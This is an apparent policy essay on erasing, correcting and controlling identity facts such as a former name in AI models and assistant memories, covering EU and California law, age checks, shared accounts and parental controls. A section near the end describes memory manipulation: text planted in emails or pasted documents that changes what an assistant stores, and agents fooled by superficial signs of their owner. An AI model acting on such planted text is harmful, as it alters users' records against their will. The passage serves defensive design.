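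A company may avoid the question of cost by claiming that it can't find the person in its data. Under Article 11, an organisation that cannot identify someone in its data doesn't have to collect more information to respond to a request. CNIL accepts that developers will usually be able to show that they can't tell which weights correspond to one person. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that this could become a loophole. CNIL partly closes it by letting people supply details that help the company identify them. It also helps by recommending that developers of generative models prepare a set of questions to test what a model has memorised about someone.

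The survey groups the remaining obstacles into those inside the model and those between companies. Unlearning and output filters have known weaknesses, and Graßhoff and colleagues warn that removing data can also expose it. Someone who can query the model before and after the removal may be able to work out what changed, and some studies recovered the removed data this way. If a company updates its model continually, every later version may have inherited the data as well.

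Copies are harder still. One company may train a model, a second adapt it for customer support, and a third build the result into a shop's website. Graßhoff and colleagues call these later versions "models in the dark", because companies typically know only their immediate supplier and customers, and users may not know that the earlier models exist. What the first company has to do after an erasure depends on how it shared the model:

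| How the company shares its model | Duty towards others after an erasure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only as an online service | None, since it has the only copy | Removing the data from that copy |
| With selected partners | Inform each partner, unless this is impossible or disproportionate, and in CNIL's view send an updated model | Partners may have built other models on the old one |
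| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to inform others who use the data | Nearly impossible to reach everyone |

Meta's Llama models had passed a billion downloads by March 2025, so the third case matters. Publishing a cleaned version would also leave the old one in circulation, and anyone with both could compare them. Still, companies have a greater legal duty here for erasure than for correction. Graßhoff and colleagues note that the right to rectification doesn't include the duty to inform others about data a company has made public.

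### What OpenAI said it could search

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes OpenAI's answers to a complaint about ChatGPT, and is a rare account of what a developer can do with its training data. In June 2023, a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used for training. They complained to the Dutch data protection authority that October, and the case then moved to Ireland.

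OpenAI explained that its training data are unstructured and have no index for looking up a person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but this would not find everything about that person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. When the complainant also objected to the use of their data for training, OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

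The Irish authority then asked the complainant whether they were still dissatisfied. It received no reply and recorded the complaint as settled, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI's answer was sufficient. It also did not decide what Article 17 required, because the complaint concerned access and objection.

The offer would only partly help Dana. Excluding her account is useful because her chats are probably the main source of the old name. A filter for her email address would also catch some web pages. But a filter for "Daniel" would remove text about millions of other people, and one for her full former name would miss pages that use only part of it. Neither excluding her account nor filtering would change models that OpenAI had already trained.

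CNIL's guidance focuses more on the period before training, when data are easy to delete. It recommends that developers who collect text from the web keep the address of each page, so that they can tell people where their data came from. It also recommends leaving some time between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights before their data affect the model's weights.

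### Changes to the GDPR

The EU is considering amendments that would affect data in models as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part on the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part on data protection is not yet law (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

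The proposed amendment closest to erasure covers sensitive data, such as health or religion, that end up in a model despite efforts to keep them out. The law firm William Fry reproduces the Commission's text in its briefing *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025). A company that finds such data would have to remove them. If removal takes disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to prevent the model from using the data in its output and keep them from third parties. The Commission gave re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort, in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

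The clause would write into law a form of suppression that does not count as erasure today. It would amend Article 9, on sensitive data, but not Article 17, so a person could still argue for full erasure. In practice, a company would have a much better answer to that argument than it has now. The clause would not cover Dana's old name unless the name revealed something sensitive. Oddly, the law would specify what to do about a diagnosis in the weights but not about a name.

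A 2026 paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed limiting the exception to incidental and leftover data. In *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor welcome the aim but ask for improvements, including a clearer scope.

The member states also want to state explicitly that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. People would keep their right to object. This would settle a disputed question in favour of companies, though many already rely on that basis. The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). In France, the human rights league LDH joined a coalition that was still urging lawmakers to change course in November (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

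### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

A lawsuit that doesn't involve the user can also stop a deletion. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. They argued that chats that users had deleted could contain evidence, such as signs that people used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

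OpenAI told users that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as business customers who used its models through its programming interface without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

In October, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's general duty to save new logs as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI went back to its normal deletion periods. The logs it had already saved remained available for the case, and it had to keep saving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

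When a user deleted a chat in July 2025, it disappeared from her history, but OpenAI kept a copy. According to OpenAI, only a small legal and security team could access these copies, so they should not have caused ChatGPT to bring up an old name. However, a user who needed the record itself erased could not do this through her settings.

The order is also hard to reconcile with Article 17. The exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims fits better because it doesn't specify where the claim must be brought. But it applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary, and it seems doubtful that a dispute over newspaper articles made it necessary to keep a European user's chats about her divorce.

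### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask a business to delete personal information that it collected *from* them. Unlike in Europe, they don't need a specific ground. The exceptions are broader than in Europe and include security, debugging, legal obligations and some internal uses the person would expect. The rules on backups are also clearer than in Europe. A business can wait to delete data from a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose.

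The words "from them" cover the chat in which Dana typed "Daniel", but apparently not what her brother told his assistant about her. It is harder to say whether they cover a gender the assistant guessed, because the company produced the guess itself. European law covers all three because it applies to any personal data about her, whatever the source.

California's legislation is more explicit than the GDPR about AI models. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. A company therefore can't argue that a name stops being personal information once it is in the weights if the model can output it. But the bill changed only the definition of personal information. The right to deletion still covers only information that a business collected from the person, so it doesn't cover Dana's name if the model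 learned it from a former employer's website. The name may also not count as personal information, because the act excludes much of what is lawfully public.

California also lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, which had to start processing these requests in August 2026. These requests don't cover Dana's assistant, because the law defines brokers as businesses that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. To have "Daniel" removed from a model trained on her chats, she has to ask the AI company itself, and the act doesn't specify whether the company would then have to retrain the model.

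## Who may change an identity fact

A right to correction does not settle whose account of the facts a company should accept. For Dana's name, the obvious answer is hers. A simple rule would extend this to every identity fact in an assistant's memory, so that the user's word always settles it. The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. The user knows the fact better than anyone else.
2. She bears the harm if the entry is wrong.
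3. The entry serves only her.

All three hold for the name an assistant uses to greet Dana and sign her letters. Asking her for proof would not prevent fraud, because anyone who wants a letter signed with a false name can type that name in. If she changes her mind, she can change the entry back in seconds.

The rule also depends on the assumptions that the user has no reason to lie and that the words the system acts on are really hers. For some identity facts, one of these assumptions or one of the premises is false.

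### Facts that unlock something

A 15-year-old knows her age but may have a reason to misstate it. Constantin reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) that OpenAI was rolling out a restricted version of ChatGPT to every user under 18 it could detect. That version would be pointless if users could leave it by typing a new birth date.

OpenAI therefore estimates age as well as asking for it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals the software uses, such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she is active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds the user's stated age. The estimate can override a stated birth date and can change later, so an adult may be moved to the teen version. The settings page shows her age category but doesn't let her edit her date of birth.

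To override the age OpenAI has predicted for her, she has to go through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. The ID must show her full name, her date of birth and a clear photo. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting her age. In some places, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the law requires an age check before a person can keep using the service.

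If Dana's driving licence still reads "Daniel", she has to show a stranger her old name to complete an ID check. Persona also compares the selfie with the photo on the ID, which could cause trouble for someone whose appearance has changed. A selfie alone avoids both problems where Persona accepts it.

Age estimates go wrong in both directions. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Suppose it also mistook 5% of adults for minors (an invented figure) and that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors. It would then place 88 minors and 45 adults in the teen version, so about a third of the people there would be adults. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure, which protects more minors but misplaces more adults. TechRadar's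 *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who object to handing over more personal data to correct a mistake they didn't make.

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. In certain US states, its mobile app relies on the age that Apple's or Google's app store supplies, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. Anthropic can't change that age. If a parent entered it when setting up a family account, an adult child may need the parent's help to correct it.

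A service may also require proof of a professional licence instead of taking the user's word for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free version of ChatGPT for doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Applicants need a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies a US health provider, and a licence that an outside company can verify.

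A user's own statement should be enough for an ordinary memory entry, because an assistant told that its user is a pharmacist can skip the basics. The system should store what the user says about herself separately from what someone has verified, and only the verified entry should grant access to anything. Otherwise, any text that could get into memory could also grant access. The amount of proof required should depend on what a false answer would give access to, so a fact used only in a greeting should need none. Under the Deldits judgment, even a state authority may ask only for evidence it reasonably needs.

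### Facts about someone else

Dana's friend Leo has used an assistant for years, and its memory contains the entry "Leo's best friend is Daniel". When he asks it to invite forty people to a surprise party, it uses Dana's old name. The account is Leo's, so under the simple rule he decides what the entry says. But Dana knows her name better than he does, and she is harmed most when forty people read the wrong one. Only the third premise supports letting Leo decide, because his notes exist to help him.

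Letting Dana change Leo's notes directly would still be a mistake. The company would have to search his account at someone else's request, and its answer could reveal to her what he had said about her. It would also have to verify that the person asking was Dana. A general right to rewrite notes about oneself would be dangerous too, since a violent man could use it to remove "He hit me in March" from the memory of his former wife's assistant.

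Leo has a strong interest in keeping a record of his experiences and his opinions of people. He also has some interest in keeping the name "Daniel", because he needs it to find old emails and photos. He has little interest in having his assistant give other people a name that Dana no longer uses. If she writes to him "I go by Dana now", his assistant could ask him whether to update the entry. Leo would keep control of his notes, and Dana would learn nothing about them. If he refused, she would have to persuade him herself, as she would if the name were in his paper address book.

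Researchers have paid little attention to people in Dana's position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. It recorded 123 ways someone else became involved, only 8 of them through information in a user's messages, files or other data. These counts measure what researchers studied, not how often it happens. The protections researchers had built for people who don't use the assistant mostly limit what microphones and cameras capture, so they don't help with an old name in a friend's notes.

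The review also describes how an assistant can combine scattered messages, calendar entries and documents to infer sensitive things about a user's friends. An assistant could probably work out from Leo's inbox that Daniel and Dana are the same person, even if this isn't written in any entry.

### One memory, several people

On a shared account, "the user" can be several people. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared subscriptions to AI services, most often ChatGPT, and interviewed 36. One interviewee counted ten users on the account, and three interviewees did not know exactly how many there were. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and university forums, so the sample does not show how common sharing is.

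If two people who share an account each type "My name is...", a memory that stores only one current name will apply one person's name to both. Anyone on the account may also be able to read or reverse a correction. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the study, people left out sensitive details, deleted their chats or moved to private accounts because they expected others to look. Separate memories for each person would solve most of these problems, but OpenAI prohibits account sharing, so it has little reason to build them.

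Owners and administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can manage its memory settings. OpenAI turns its newer memory system off by default in healthcare and some other regulated workspaces. An employer has good reason to decide whether an assistant may keep notes about patients or clients, but much less reason to decide what the assistant calls Dana, except on documents such as a contract.

Some workplace systems also share memories between colleagues. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe one from Microsoft that labels each memory as public or private. A user *u* may read a memory *m* if

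m is public, or owner(m) = u,

and may update or delete it only if

owner(m) = u,

where the owner is the user who created it. This stops a colleague from overwriting Dana's entries. But if a colleague has stored "Daniel runs the warehouse project" as a public memory, everyone can read it and Dana can't correct it. The rule protects the author of an entry, who is not always the person it describes. A better version would let that person attach a correction, which the assistant would have to use when it mentioned her name.

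The labels can also be wrong, because a model assigns them. In tests on 672 invented interactions, the best model chose the right label 96% of the time. A user who says "I'm going by Dana now" could be telling the whole office or only the assistant, and a wrong guess could out her to her colleagues. Keeping identity facts private until their owner chooses to share them would be safer.

Parents have a different kind of power. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains what happens when a parent links their account to a teenager's:

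| Action | Parent | Teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Read the teenager's chats | No | Yes |
| Turn the use of saved memories on or off | Yes | No |
| Decide whether OpenAI may train on the chats | Yes | No |
| Unlink the accounts | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI notifies the parent |

Suppose a 15-year-old whose family calls him Emily has asked ChatGPT to call him Theo, and he has not come out at home. The parental controls don't let his parents read that request, but they do let them turn memory off. OpenAI says ChatGPT then neither saves nor uses memories. On ordinary accounts, turning off saved memories also turns off the use of past chats, and OpenAI schedules what it had remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. If linked accounts work the same way, a parent could erase the name "Theo" without seeing it. OpenAI's list of settings for parents doesn't include custom instructions, so he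 could probably keep the name there.

Theo can unlink the accounts, but the notification might prompt the conversation he wants to avoid. While they are linked, he also can't opt out of training, which is on by default. Even without the controls, parents can look at the screen. Chen and colleagues cite research in which parents inspected their children's chat histories and screened their prompts.

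Parents have a reasonable case for some control. They are responsible for a child who may be in distress, and they can't help with something they don't know about. OpenAI partly meets this concern by notifying a linked parent when trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm, without sharing the conversation. But changing a name gives Theo no new access, and he can change it back, while telling his parents can't be undone. It therefore seems right to let parents decide whether an assistant has a memory, but not read or edit the name in it.

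The assistant can also out him by following his wishes too literally. If he asks for a thank-you note to his grandmother, the assistant should check which name to sign.

### Changes that nobody intended

An assistant reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as emails, web pages, shared documents and transcripts of other people's speech. If the software treats a sentence in one of these as the user's own statement, it can change an entry that nobody meant to change. The audit by Jarin and colleagues found this risk with pasted text.

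Someone can deliberately change an identity fact in another person's assistant by writing text meant to influence what it stores. Chen and colleagues describe studies in which one user's ordinary-looking messages changed how a shared assistant later behaved, and others in which agents accepted superficial signs that they were dealing with their owner. Voice assistants can mistake a nearby speaker for the user.

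An assistant can protect identity facts by asking for confirmation before it changes them. ChatGPT already does this for parental controls. When a parent requests a change in a chat, ChatGPT shows the change and waits for the parent to select "Allow" or "Deny". It could do the same for a name, so that a pasted letter couldn't change the name without the user's approval. *MemPrivacy* (2026) describes a policy that keeps direct identifiers out of general long-term memory by default. If a user's employer, job title and city appear together, the policy requires the model to explain the privacy risk and ask whether to proceed.

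Source labels help with changes that no one has confirmed. An entry marked "from an email, 3 May" deserves less trust than one marked "you said this in a chat", and software can prevent the first from replacing the second. Labels can also explain why an old fact has come up. A participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) wanted the assistant to explain why it mentioned something from an earlier conversation, "instead of just randomly bringing up previous conversations". ChatGPT leaves its memory sources out of shared links, so the recipient won't see that a reply drew on "Daniel's CV".

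A version history lets the user see and reverse a change she missed. It would help Dana, for example, if a partner with access to her phone changed her name back to "Daniel". A rule that only the author may delete a memory adds protection, but on a personal account "author" has to mean the account holder. If it meant whoever wrote the source text, only Dana's bank could delete an entry taken from its email.

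### Undoing a change and erasing a fact

A history can restore an old entry only by keeping it, and an erasure works only if the history goes too. For an ordinary user, a compromise is to keep deleted entries for a limited time. Suppose a deletion is a mistake with probability *p*, that losing the entry for good would cost *L*, and that the user takes τ days on average to notice. If keeping the entry costs *h* per day in risk of exposure, a history that lasts *T* days has an expected cost of about

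hT + pL e^(−T/τ).

This is lowest at

T = τ ln(pL / (hτ)),

or at T = 0 if pL is smaller than hτ. With invented values of 2% for *p*, 100 for *L*, 5 days for τ and 0.1 for *h*, the best period is about a week. If exposure is ten times as costly, the best period is zero.

No single period therefore suits everyone. A woman hiding from an abuser needs to erase her old name immediately, including any line in the history that says she changed it. But immediate erasure would also let an abuser who got into her account destroy entries she needed. Requiring her password again first would reduce that risk, unless he knew it.

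### What the safeguards cost an honest user

Each request for confirmation interrupts the user. The ChatGPT users whose memories Dash and colleagues studied had about 32 entries each, so asking about every entry would have meant about 32 interruptions per person. Asking only about entries that contained a name would have meant about four. That seems acceptable, though people who see many such questions may start approving them without reading. The question also doesn't need to repeat the old name. If a user has changed her name from Daniel to Dana, the assistant can ask "Use Dana from now on?" instead of "Change Daniel to Dana?", which would show her the old name again.

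Source labels reduce privacy somewhat, because the system has to store more about where each fact came from and who supplied it. Chen and colleagues warn that such records can make people easier to trace. A label may also contain the old name, for example in the title of a source file.

Hiding old values in a version history until Dana asks for them would make an accidental glimpse of "Daniel" less likely, but someone searching her account could still find the name. The rule that only an entry's author may delete it doesn't limit her in her own memory, but in a shared memory she depends on the colleague who wrote the entry.

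Requiring proof places the greatest burden on users, and the burden is much heavier for some than for others. Someone who has never changed their name or appearance may need only a few minutes and a passport. Dana may first have to update her passport, which could require a court order or a fee, and until then each check exposes the name she is trying to stop using. Requiring proof may be reasonable for access to a service meant only for adults or clinicians, but the lack of it would be a poor reason for an assistant to keep calling her Daniel.
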